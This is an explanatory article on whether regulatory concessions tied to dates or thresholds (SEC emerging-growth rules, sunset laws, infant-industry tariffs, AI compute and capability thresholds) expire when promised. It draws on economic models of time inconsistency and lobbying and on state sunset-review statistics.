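# Do regulatory concessions tied to capability thresholds expire when promised?

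## What threshold-tied concessions are and how they can end

Under a threshold-tied concession, a government relaxes a rule for a particular industry or group of firms and promises to restore it in full on a set date or once some measured quantity reaches a set level. The United States made such a promise to newly public companies in 2012. An "emerging growth company", as the law calls it, may give investors two years of audited accounts instead of three, may disclose less about executive pay, and need not have an outside auditor vouch for its internal financial controls. These privileges last for five fiscal years after the company first lists its shares, according to *Emerging Growth Companies* (2024), a summary by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. They end sooner if annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if the company issues more than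 $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years, or if it becomes a "large accelerated filer", the SEC's category for the biggest listed companies.

To describe any such concession, one needs to know who benefits, what the government has relaxed, what ends the relaxation, who does the measuring, and what the default is. The default is whatever happens if nobody acts when the date or the threshold arrives. Here the beneficiaries are newly listed firms, and the relaxed rules concern disclosure and audit. Each firm does its own measuring, from its accounts and its share price. The default is that the firm loses its privileges. No official has to decide that a particular company has grown up, which makes this a self-executing trigger: crossing the line changes the rule with no further decision by anyone. (Only the individual firm's privileges run out, though. The category itself has no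 closing date, and each year's new listings enter it afresh.)

A sunset clause ends a law or exemption on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Temporary Legislation*, a historical and theoretical study of temporary laws in the United States, Gersen (2007) argues that they differ from permanent laws only in their default, and that this difference has large effects. Opponents of a permanent exemption need a majority to repeal it, while supporters of an exemption with a sunset clause need a majority to renew it. Because legislatures find it hard to pass anything, the side that wins if nothing passes has a large advantage.

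### Dates, thresholds and findings

Some concessions end on a date, some at a measured threshold, and some when an official finds that the industry is ready for the full rule.

An expiry date leaves little to argue about, but it is a guess, made years in advance, about when the industry will be able to bear the rule. If the industry grows slower or faster than expected, the concession will end too early or too late.

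A threshold ties the end of a concession to something about the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a stated value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity may be the firm's number of employees, the cost of what it makes, a property of the product such as a toy's lead content, or the product's reach. The European Union, for example, puts extra duties on online platforms with 45 million monthly users. Often the quantity is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the rule is about. The SEC sorts companies by "public float", the market value of shares in outside hands, as a proxy for how closely investors follow them. A threshold therefore needs someone to measure the quantity, and it works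 only as long as the proxy stays linked to what the rule is about.

An official making a finding can consider evidence that no single number captures. But if the official never makes the finding, the concession stays in place. An industry's lawyers can also argue for a long time about what "ready" means.

Real laws mix these ways of ending. Since 2004, commercial spaceflight in the United States has been exempt from most federal rules on the safety of people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Space Flight* page gives 1 January 2028 as the current end of the exemption, after several extensions. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, the Secretary of Transportation "may propose" rules from that date, so the ban on rulemaking ends on a set date but the rules still have to be written.

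### Relaxing until a line and tightening above one

The emerging-growth rule relaxes duties until a firm reaches a certain size or age. Most AI laws with thresholds instead impose duties only above a stated level, as the EU's AI Act does for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The two designs have much the same effect on firms below the threshold, which have lighter duties for now. Both also include a promise, explicit in the first and implicit in the second, that the rule will apply once the industry has grown to the threshold.

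The designs fail differently because firms must win an extension to keep a relaxation that has an end date, while firms below a tightening threshold may only need to prevent an update. A threshold is chosen for the technology of that year and later becomes too low or too high. If it comes to cover too many models, the covered firms will press to raise it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, which suggests how much pressure could build. If developers instead learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, the threshold has to come down, and someone has to propose new duties for firms that have none.

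Either way, keeping the promise requires an official, some years later, to disappoint a few firms that know exactly what they stand to lose, for the benefit of a public that mostly will not notice. The official who made the promise has often left by then. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that a policymaker has good reason to make a promise today but will prefer to break it when it falls due.

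### Training compute and capability tests

Lawmakers who regulate AI would like to measure capability, meaning what a model can do and how much harm that could cause. A capability threshold, in the broad sense, is any stated level of performance, size or ability at which a rule starts, stops or changes. Most thresholds so far have used training compute.

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, repeatedly changing those numbers slightly until the network predicts the data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

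Lawmakers have practical reasons to use compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues note that fairly authoritative methods exist for counting operations, that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. A firm can then learn that it is covered while it still has time to comply. Compute also used to track capability fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, writes in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that when the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from raw data, took 90 to 99 per cent of total compute, and more of this training reliably produced a stronger model.

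That link has weakened. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training, from data generated by other models, and from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26, so it would not have covered those models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easily applied first filter, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise recommends using it to select models for further testing.

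The other main option is a capability test, which gives the finished model a collection of tasks, such as finding security flaws in software, and scores the results. The score is a much closer measure of what the law is meant to address, but it is available only after the model has been trained. It is hard to require careful handling of training data from a developer who learns only afterwards that the rule applied.

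Test scores are also less reliable than they look. Testers usually cap how much computing an AI system may use on a task, and *More compute, more capability*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the cap changes the capability measured. A law that sets a pass mark without specifying the cap therefore leaves the threshold partly undefined. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most tests also saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Kaplan discusses a third possible measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a month earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan values it as a research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a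 limit.

The firm usually controls the means of taking any of these measurements. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which firms published nothing and outsiders could not tell which were exempt and which were breaking the rule. Outside assessors can help only as far as the firm lets them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, stated its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. That reason may well be sincere, but a regulator with no other evidence would still have to take the assessor's word.

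### Six outcomes

Nearly everything that can happen to a promised ending falls under one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ended on time | The full rule returned on the promised date or at the promised level. |
| Ended early | The legislature or regulator withdrew the concession before then. |
| Extended | A later end took the place of the original one. |
| Made permanent | The concession stayed and lost its end altogether. |
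| Threshold revised | The level, or the way of measuring it, changed who was covered, with no formal renewal. |
| Replaced | The concession lapsed, and a different measure gave the same firms comparable relief. |

One concession can pass through several of these. In 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, Congress required companies to have an outside auditor attest to their internal financial controls. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a rule proposal that also recounts the history of the existing rules, describes how the agency repeatedly postponed compliance for the smallest companies from 2003 to 2009. In 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The right entry is a single case, "extended, then made permanent", because recording only the final state would hide six years of postponement, and counting each postponement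 separately would make one concession look like many broken promises.

Threshold revision is the easiest outcome to miss because nobody has to vote on a renewal or call it one. The same SEC proposal, for example, would raise the threshold for large accelerated filers from $700 million of public float to $2 billion. It would also require a company to have been reporting to the SEC for 60 months, up from 12, before it can count as one. Every company that is not a large accelerated filer would get the lighter treatment that emerging growth companies have now, for as long as it stays below the threshold.

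### When renewal breaks the promise and when it does not

A concession that does not end on time should not automatically count as a failure. One old argument for temporary laws is that they force legislators to reconsider them. Gersen traces it to Alexander Hamilton's defence of the constitutional clause that limits army funding to two years at a time, so that legislators must regularly debate the question and vote in front of their constituents. If reconsideration is the purpose, legislators will sometimes rightly decide to continue a concession. They may have learned that the industry is still fragile, or that the suspended rule was a bad one.

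Some places require such a review by law. West Virginia University's *There Goes the Sun*, a blog post that favours sunset laws, describes the Texas procedure: a state agency evaluates itself, the staff of a standing commission analyse it independently, the commission holds public hearings and makes recommendations, and the agency closes unless the legislature acts. A legislature that renews an agency through this process has not broken a promise.

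So we can conclude little from the fact that a concession was renewed. The more useful evidence is mostly about procedure. Did the original law say what the industry had to achieve, and did the renewal measure the industry against that? Was the review finished before the vote, were the reviewers free to recommend ending the concession, and did the legislature follow their recommendation? It also helps to know who asked for the renewal and whether circumstances had changed since the first promise. If the answers are poor, the renewal looks like capture, the steering of a rule or regulator towards the interests of the firms it governs.

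The answers are often mixed. When Congress exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's attestation in 2010, it also ordered a study of the next tier, companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million. The SEC's staff reported in 2011 that compliance costs had fallen significantly since the agency and the audit regulator revised their guidance, and did not recommend changing who had to comply. In 2020 the SEC nonetheless exempted companies with low revenues, because fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. This was a real reason, and the agency gave it publicly, but it was not new, since the difficulty for small companies had been the original reason for delay.

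The 2026 proposal to raise the SEC's threshold from $700 million to $2 billion looks like maintenance when judged by the threshold's original purpose. When the SEC set the threshold in 2005, it covered about 18 per cent of companies and nearly 95 per cent of the market's total float. Share prices have since risen but the threshold has not changed, so it now covers 35.4 per cent of companies. A $2 billion threshold would cover 19.2 per cent of companies and 93.5 per cent of the float, close to the 2005 proportions.

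The rest of the package is harder to defend on those terms. Georgiev (2026), a law professor writing to the SEC to oppose the proposal in its current form, objects that Congress designed emerging-growth status as a "temporary on-ramp with specified exit conditions", and that lighter disclosure would now become the permanent default for about 81 per cent of the domestic companies that the SEC analysed. The group would at first include GE Vernova, a power-equipment maker with a public float of $144 billion and some 75,000 employees, because it separated from General Electric too recently to meet the 60-month condition for large filers. GE Vernova already meets the full requirements, so it is a poor example of a company that needs more time to prepare. The SEC argues that lighter rules will draw more companies into public markets, but Georgiev calls the evidence for that "mixed at best".

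### Why collected cases give no base rate

A renewal rate calculated from well-known examples is likely to overstate how often concessions are extended. An extension produces a bill, a lobbying campaign, press coverage and later a law review article, while a concession that lapses on schedule, with nobody fighting to keep it, may leave no trace beyond an expired provision in the statute book.

Suppose a legislature grants 100 concessions, of which 80 lapse on time and 20 are extended. If scholars and journalists write about one in twenty of the lapses and half of the extensions, the literature will contain four lapses and ten extensions. A reader who counts those cases will find a renewal rate of 71 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

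Well-known temporary laws are not always renewed. Gersen compares the Patriot Act, most of whose temporary surveillance powers Congress renewed in 2006 after a fierce debate, with the federal ban on certain assault weapons, which lapsed after ten years despite proposals to make it permanent. People remember both because they were controversial. Gersen's larger point is that such laws are a small part of temporary legislation, and that an overwhelming share of what Congress enacts is temporary in one way or another. Case histories can show how an extension comes about and who wanted it, but measuring how often concessions expire when promised requires a complete list of promises, compiled without regard to how they turned out.

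## Models of why a promised end is not kept

Economists have studied such promises mostly by looking at infant industries, which are new domestic industries that a government protects from foreign competition on the grounds that they will later manage without help. Cases range from nineteenth-century American tariffs on steel rails and tinplate to current American and European tariffs on electric cars. The same reasoning applies to other concessions if we substitute an exemption for the tariff and readiness to comply with the full rule for the industry's falling costs.

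Two old tests set out when such protection is worth granting. The Mill test, which John Stuart Mill proposed in 1848, requires that the industry eventually survive foreign competition without protection. Mill also wrote that producers should never expect help "beyond the time for a fair trial" of their abilities. Charles Bastable, a later economist, thought the Mill test too lenient. The Bastable test also requires that the future benefits make up for the cost of the protection, with distant benefits counting for less than near ones.

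*When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz 2005) shows how to apply Bastable's test when the learning period is short enough to ignore discounting. Suppose an industry's cost per unit falls steadily from $20 to $10 over its first million units. Learning then costs the country $5 million, however long the industry takes to make those units. If having the industry leaves the country $500,000 a year better off than relying on imports, the country needs ten years to recover that cost. An industry can pass Mill's test but fail Bastable's, especially if its product is so similar to the imported one that consumers gain little from having both.

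Both tests are about the industry. A government can apply them perfectly on the day it grants protection and still fail to end it.

### A firm that expects renewal

Time inconsistency can explain why a promised end is not kept, even when officials are honest and nobody lobbies them. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this general problem in 1977, using houses on a flood plain as one example. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But if people build anyway, defending the houses becomes the sensible thing to do, and people who foresee this will build.

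*Discretionary Trade Policy and Excessive Protection* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1987) applies the idea to tariffs. In its model, a benevolent government wants to redistribute income. An unexpected tariff redistributes more than one people have planned for, so the government is tempted to give more protection than it announced. Once people expect this, the tariff no longer surprises them, but it is still excessive.

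A small game with invented numbers shows how the problem affects a promised end. A government protects a manufacturer for five years and announces that protection will then stop. During those years the firm can spend $30 million on modern machinery. After five years the government sees whether the firm did so, and either ends protection or renews it for another five years. The table gives the results in millions of dollars. The firm's figures are net of its spending on machinery. The other figures cover everyone else in the country, the only people whose welfare this government considers.

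| | Government ends protection | Government renews protection |
|---|---|---|
| Firm modernised | Firm 20, everyone else 60 | Firm 30, everyone else 40 |
| Firm did not modernise | Firm 0, everyone else −50 | Firm 40, everyone else −20 |

If the firm has modernised, the government does better by ending protection (60 against 40). If it has not, ending protection would close the factory, so the government does better by renewing (−20 against −50). The firm can predict this, and it will make $40 million by waiting but only $20 million by modernising, so it waits and the government renews. Everyone else loses $20 million when they could have gained $60 million. The government meant its promise at the start, but renewal is its best choice at the end, and five years later both sides face the same payoffs again.

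The economist Aaron Tornell described the firm's choice in similar terms in 1991, in a passage quoted in *Impatience, International Competitiveness, and Political Constraints* (Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg, 2004). A firm that invests too little "gains a renewal of future protection" and saves the cost of the capital, and it gives up only the benefit of lower costs.

Tying the end of protection to a threshold instead of a date can make matters worse. If the law protects a firm "until it is competitive", a firm that does not modernise legally keeps its protection, and the government never has to break a promise. *Warranted Skepticism*, a model in which people act on what they expect to happen to an industry, similarly finds that protecting the industry until its product is competitive on the world market is as likely to fail as to succeed.

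The argument depends on modernising earning the firm fairly little. If modern machinery earned it $80 million instead of $50 million, the firm would have $50 million left after costs, and it would modernise even though it expected to lose its protection. The leading AI developers are probably in this position, since a much better model is worth far more to them than relief from a reporting duty. They are therefore unlikely to hold back their models to stay under a threshold, but they may still dispute where the threshold is or whether they have crossed it.

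### What would make the end believable

The government might refuse to renew to protect its reputation. In the game, closing the factory costs the country $30 million more than renewing, so refusal makes sense if giving in would teach other protected industries to wait, and their waiting would cost more than $30 million. But an official who sees an even chance of leaving office before those costs arrive may count only half of them, and would then refuse only if they exceeded $60 million.

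In *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game*, Matsuyama (1990) studied a version with no final period, in which the government keeps threatening to open the market so that the firm will invest. He found that the best possible temporary protection can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from its strategy at any stage. But the equilibrium fails a stricter test called renegotiation-proofness. In the table, once the firm has failed to modernise, carrying out the threat leaves the firm with nothing and costs everyone else $50 million. Both sides would rather drop the threat and start again, and a firm that expects this has no reason to fear the threat.

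A treaty can help by making renewal expensive. If retaliation by trading partners would cost the country $40 million, renewing would mean a loss of $60 million, and the government would let the factory close. Knowing this, the firm would modernise. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg take the work of Matsuyama, Tornell and others to imply that temporary protection needs a third party of this kind. But the third party must also be willing to act. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, assume that governments can carry out trade commitments only if those commitments are self-enforcing, meaning that each government finds it worthwhile to comply. Foreign exporters give their governments a reason to complain about a tariff, but when a country exempts its own firms from a domestic safety rule, there may be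 nobody abroad with the same interest in ending the exemption.

Firms may fail to invest before protection ends even if they believe the deadline, so an unprepared industry does not prove that the deadline was doubted. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg model two domestic firms that know when the market will open and can adopt a foreign technology that costs more at first and less later. A patient firm adopts it, while an impatient firm keeps its old machines and closes when the foreign competitor arrives. If both firms are patient enough, both adopt the technology and temporary protection works as intended. If the market opens before either could finish installing it, neither adopts it.

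The same paper describes an extreme case of postponement in the Mexican textile industry. From 1927, a binding collective contract limited each weaver to six looms, although a weaver could tend 20 of the newer automatic ones. Employers and unions kept ratifying the contract with few changes until 1972, while the government raised tariffs to sustain it. When the government cut tariffs after 1985, few of the firms survived. Each postponement had widened the technological gap and made the eventual end more painful, whereas in the game the table stays the same at each expiry.

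Melitz suggests a quota, or limit on the quantity of imports, whose protection shrinks without anyone having to change it. He would set the quota at the amount of imports that consumers will want once the domestic industry has matured. While domestic goods are expensive, consumers want more imports than this, and the quota protects the industry strongly. As domestic costs fall, consumers switch to domestic goods. Once the industry has matured, they want only as many imports as the quota allows, so it no longer restricts imports.

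When demand curves are straight lines, this quota gives the same protection at each moment as a tariff of *g*(*c* − *c*\*). Here *c* is the industry's present cost per unit, *c*\* is its eventual cost, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily consumers substitute one product for the other. If *g* is 0.5 and costs fall from $20 to $10, the equivalent tariff starts at $5, drops to $2.50 when costs reach $15, and ends at zero. A fixed tariff of $2.50 would give too little help at the start and would distort what consumers buy for as long as it lasted. The government does not need to know how fast the industry will learn, which helps because, as Melitz notes, firms would have strong reasons to mislead it. He concedes that quotas usually bring in less revenue than tariffs and that they weaken competition where domestic firms have market power. But he thinks they suit a policymaker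 who is confident both that costs will fall and that any protection will be very hard to repeal.

This deals with an industry that succeeds and would like to keep its protection, but does much less about one that fails. Firms in Melitz's model learn simply by producing, whereas the firm in the table can refuse to modernise. Its costs would then stay at $20, and the quota would keep protecting it as much as before.

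Theorists disagree about how much harm a lack of commitment does when firms learn by producing. Miravete's *Time-consistent protection with learning by doing* (2001) finds that the learning is enough to overcome a government's inability to commit to its tariffs. Leahy and Neary's *Time Consistency, Learning by Doing and Infant-Industry Protection* (1994) comes close to the opposite conclusion. In its model, faster learning calls for a larger initial subsidy if the government can commit and a smaller one if it cannot. The result without commitment reverses the usual infant-industry argument, which favors helping industries that learn fast.

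The data do not clearly favour either side. Liebman and Reynolds (2010) found that temporary tariffs raised firms' spending on research and development, with no sign of the fading that some models predict as the end of protection approaches. Capital investment fell, however, as one would expect from the firm in the table, though one would not expect that firm to spend more on research.

### Lobbying for renewal

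The government in the table renews the concession because closing the factory would hurt the country. Theories of lobbying assume a less public-spirited government. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise much more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a concession is worth $20 million to each of five firms and costs 50 million consumers $3 each. The country loses $50 million overall, but each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, while $3 is too little to make reading the bill worthwhile for any consumer.

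George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and generally get it in a form that suits them, which is the idea behind the term capture. On this view, whether a concession ends has little to do with whether the industry is ready for it to end. Legislators renew it when the beneficiaries are few and organised and the losers are many and scattered. They let it lapse when it also hurts some other organised group, as a steel tariff hurts carmakers. The beneficiaries would prefer a permanent concession, and they would probably be happy if an agency quietly revised the threshold.

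Xu (2006), in *Infant Industry and Political Economy of Trade Protection*, models how tariffs change as a protected industry grows, under a government that values both national welfare and political contributions. The tariff the industry needs to survive falls over time as its workers gain skills. But the tariff it can obtain by lobbying rises, because a larger industry gains more from protection and offers larger contributions. The lobbying tariff is lower if the government puts more weight on welfare, or if ownership is spread widely, since owners are also consumers.

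The government sets the tariff at the higher of the needed tariff and the lobbying tariff. Suppose that, at five-year intervals, the needed tariff falls from 30 per cent to 20, 10 and zero, while the lobbying tariff rises from 9 per cent to 18, 27 and 36. The actual tariff is then 30 per cent, followed by 20, 27 and 36. At first it falls, much as the government promised, and an observer might conclude that the policy is working. Then it rises, although the industry needs less protection every year. Without the early protection, there would have been no industry to form a lobby.

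Some governments may want protection to last. Daun, Galiani and Torrens describe a populist government that expects to lose power. Capital is costly to move, so owners who have invested in protected industries will defend protection after the government has gone. The government may therefore choose a tariff over a more efficient way of helping its supporters, because its successors could easily overturn the more efficient policy.

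In Xu's model, trade negotiations weaken the domestic lobby by setting a foreign lobby against it, and the tariff falls back towards what the industry needs. He sees this in China's long effort to join the world trading system. China's average tariff fell from 36 per cent in 1993 to 10 per cent in 2005. In the 1997 cuts, the tariff on televisions, by then a fairly mature industry, fell from 50 to 35 per cent, while the tariff on cars fell only from 120 to 100 per cent. The difference between industries fits the model. The overall decline is weaker evidence, because under almost any theory a country that wanted to join the World Trade Organization would have had to cut its tariffs.

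Fred McChesney, a law professor, argued that politicians profit by threatening to take away something valuable and then accepting contributions not to do it. He set out this theory of rent extraction in 1987 and expanded it in *Money for Nothing* (1997). An expiry date works well as such a threat because nobody has to voice it. Legislators can collect contributions every two years if they renew a concession for two years at a time, but only once if they make it permanent. The industry would also pay far less than full value for a permanent concession, because a later legislature could still repeal it.

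The rent-extraction model predicts a different pattern of renewals from Stigler's, although the concession survives in both. If firms get what they want, as in Stigler's model, temporary concessions should become permanent fairly soon. If legislators are extracting rents, renewals should be short and frequent, and contributions should rise before each expiry date. Short renewals are weak evidence on their own, because legislators who sincerely want to keep reviewing a concession would also renew it for short periods. The timing of contributions is better evidence, though it cannot show whether the legislator asked for the money or the firm offered it.

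### When only the industry knows it has matured

In the game above, the government could see whether the firm had modernised, but governments often cannot. Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang (2022), in *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection*, cite Stephen Breyer's observation that when the regulator setting American tyre standards needed to know what certain tests would cost, a firm could easily supply a high estimate. They use a model, revised in July 2025, to study what a government should do when an industry can hide that its costs have fallen.

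In the model, foreign firms make a product at no cost, while the domestic industry starts with a positive cost per unit. At a random moment, the domestic cost falls to zero and stays there. The more the industry produces, the sooner this is likely to happen. The country benefits from domestic production in ways that the industry cannot charge for, such as knowledge that spreads to other firms. The government pays the industry's production costs until it matures. It can see how much the industry produces, but not whether the industry's costs have fallen.

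If the government could see costs, it should support a constant level of output until the industry matured, however long that took. Every industry would then mature eventually and pass the Mill test. A new government would have no reason to change the policy, because an industry that is still immature in its tenth year has the same prospects as in its first.

Others have reached less hopeful conclusions. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg describe a 1995 paper by Wright in which the promise fails even though everyone can see the firm's effort and costs. They also say that making subsidies conditional on investment does not solve the problem in Tornell's model. Ravikumar and colleagues, however, cite Tornell's article for the view that conditions do solve it when the government has full information. Conditions can work only if the government will really cut off a firm that fails to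 meet them, which is the same kind of promise as the original one. The question hardly arises in the model of Ravikumar and colleagues, because the government chooses the level of output and the industry has no investment to withhold.

Hidden costs give the industry a reason to keep quiet. Once it has matured, it no longer has any costs for the subsidy to cover, and it can keep the money. To get an honest report, the government has to offer a reward at least as large as everything the industry could collect by staying silent. Ravikumar and colleagues show that the best reward for reporting at time *t* is

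*M*(*t*) = ∫ *e*^(−*r*(*s*−*t*)) *c* *q*(*s*) d*s*,

with the integral running from *t* onwards. Here *c* is the original cost per unit, *q*(*s*) is the output planned for time *s*, and *r* is the interest rate. The formula adds up the remaining subsidies and discounts them to the present. An early report therefore earns more than a late one.

With the reward included, the government spends as much as if it paid the subsidy for the whole planned period, whether or not the industry had matured. Late protection is therefore poor value, because the industry has probably matured by then and no longer needs it. The best plan starts with less protection than a fully informed government would give and reduces it towards zero.

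The 2022 version includes a special case in which protection is either fully on or fully off, and its formulas give exact answers for any set of numbers. Suppose that supplying the whole market costs the domestic industry $100 million a year, that relying on imports does the country $80 million of harm a year, that the interest rate is 5 per cent, and that an industry at full output takes five years on average to mature. At the start, the government pays $100 million a year to avoid $80 million of harm and to gain a chance of avoiding that harm permanently, which is worth another $320 million a year. This total benefit of $400 million arises only if the industry is still immature, but the government pays the $100 million either way. After 6.9 years, the chance that the industry is still immature has fallen to one in four, so the expected benefit is only $100 million and protection should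 stop.

An industry that matures after two years and reports it receives $437 million, the same amount it would make by staying silent until protection ended. If it matures after six years, the payment is $91 million. The table compares this plan with the alternatives. The last column adds up the harm from imports and the government's payments, discounted to the start.

| Policy | Chance that the industry ever matures | Cost to consumers and taxpayers |
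|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | $1,600 million |
| Costs visible: full protection until maturity | 100% | $400 million |
| Costs hidden, promise binding: full protection for 6.9 years | 75% | $869 million |
| Costs hidden, promise not binding: a quarter of full output until maturity | 100% | $1,100 million |

Under the binding plan, one industry in four loses its protection while still immature and never recovers, but the plan is still the best available when costs are hidden. Ravikumar and colleagues therefore conclude that a good policy must pass the Bastable test but need not be certain to pass the Mill test. An industry's collapse on the promised date does not prove that the government was wrong to protect it or to end the protection.

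All this assumes that the government can bind itself indefinitely. Matsuyama and Tornell doubt that it can, and Ravikumar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would not survive a change of government. Suppose a new government takes over at the end of year seven, and the industry has honestly reported that it is still immature. Another 6.9 years of protection looks as attractive as it did at the start, so the new government starts the protection again. An industry that matured in year two and expected this would not accept $437 million, because it could make more by staying silent into the second round. The honest reporting on which the plan depends would then break down.

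The last row of the table shows a policy that later governments would have no reason to change. The government supports a steady quarter of full output for as long as the industry reports high costs. The industry takes 20 years on average to mature, and the country bears a higher cost than under the binding plan.

Ravikumar and colleagues also describe a way to avoid relying on the industry's reports. The government sets up a fund at the start ($586 million in the example) and requires a minimum level of output. The industry draws on the fund as it produces, until the money runs out, so nobody has to report or check that the industry has matured. This is attractive for any concession whose threshold is hard to measure, because it replaces the threshold with a fixed budget. But a later government could top up the fund.

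The government could also inspect the industry. The model covers only the extremes, in which the government learns the industry's costs for free or cannot learn them at all. The authors conjecture that periodic checks would be best when the government can pay to find out. Companies that judge their own AI models against a capability threshold have a similar reason to withhold information, and the outcome there also depends largely on what an outside check costs and whether the company allows it.

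### Predictions to check against the record

These accounts overlap in practice, but they differ about who gets an extension and what would prevent one.

| | Firm waits for renewal | Lobbying | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets extensions | Industries that would collapse without the concession | Organised industries, including thriving ones | Industries whose readiness outsiders cannot measure |
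| Signs before the end date | Too little investment in getting ready | More lobbying and more contributions | Industry reports that it is not ready |
| What should prevent an extension | An outside enforcer, or a government that values its reputation | An organised opponent, such as a rival industry | Independent measurement, or a reward for early reporting |

The industry's condition at the time of renewal is probably the most useful evidence of why a concession was extended. If the commitment problem is the main cause, extensions should go mostly to industries in trouble, and successful ones should lose their concessions on time. In Xu's model, by contrast, industries that have grown large keep their concessions. An industry with something to hide will also claim to be in trouble, so its condition needs to be measured with data it did not supply.

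Enforcement is harder to judge from the record. If concessions under a treaty end on time more often than others, the treaty may have made governments keep their promises. But a government that already means to end a concession gives up less by signing, so some of those concessions would have ended anyway. Cases in which a government tried to renew a concession and a treaty partner or a court prevented it are better evidence.

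If the legislature extended the concession after independent assessors had found the industry ready, hidden progress cannot be the reason. Fear of closing the industry down cannot be the reason either, unless the legislators did not believe the assessors.

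## Counts and statistical studies of sunset clauses

The closest thing to a complete record of laws with promised end dates comes from Israel. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) describes his research on temporary laws passed by the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Most of the laws he studied had expired, contrary to the common scholarly assumption that legislatures keep renewing them. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 per cent of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth. His count covers temporary laws in general, not only those that favoured an industry. Laws that expired may have been extended first, so the share that ended on the first promised date could be much lower.

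Most American counts cover general sunset laws rather than end dates on single statutes. According to West Virginia University, a general sunset law makes the legislature regularly review and reauthorise agencies or programmes. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and most states followed. Many of the agencies are licensing boards, which decide who may work in occupations such as dentistry or barbering.

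### State agencies under review

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, gathered the results of 505 reviews that 11 states conducted between 2005 and 2014.

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 |
| Texas | 79 | 14 |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 |
| Washington | 6 | 2 |
| Hawaii | 1 | 1 |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 48 | 0 |

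The overall termination rate is 21 per cent, but it falls to about 11 per cent without Ohio, which reviews an unusual number of small boards and ad hoc committees.

This rate is per review, and an agency that survives one review will face another in four to twelve years. If every review carried an 11 per cent risk of termination, about half of all agencies would survive six reviews, which would take 24 years in a state with the shortest interval and 72 in one with the longest. Agencies that survive the early reviews probably last longer than this implies, because those reviews remove the weakest.

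Some of the eliminations are also less final than they look. In 2002, Maryland's reviewers concluded that the state should keep regulating electrolysis, a method of hair removal, but that the profession had too few licensees to support its own board. Maryland terminated the State Board of Electrologists and set up an electrology committee under the Board of Nursing. Under the terms used earlier for concessions, this outcome counts as "replaced".

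Texas publishes a longer count that makes this distinction. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has conducted 603 reviews since 1977. It has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of reviews), and abolished another 54 and transferred or consolidated their work (9 per cent). The Texas Lottery Commission joined the second group in 2025, when the legislature declined to pass the bill to continue it and used another bill to move the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department.

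Even 603 is too large a denominator for a termination rate, because Texas also reviews bodies that are not up for abolition. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission notes that nine of the 12 entities under review in the 2024–25 cycle were not subject to abolishment, so the Lottery Commission was one of only three that could have been closed.

Texas also seems to be abolishing agencies less often. An older count by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, with savings figures that run to 2013, listed 37 agencies abolished outright and 42 abolished with some functions transferred. If the newer count uses the same definitions, Texas has abolished only five more agencies outright in over a decade.

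Why do legislators keep paying for reviews that close so little? Baugus and Bose began with the hypothesis that the main purpose was rent extraction from the professions that the boards regulate. They found only weak signs of this. Of the 25 states for which they had information, 20 used review committees no more partisan than the legislature itself, and in 21 the legislature's leaders took no part. (This is indirect evidence, since they did not track donations around review dates.)

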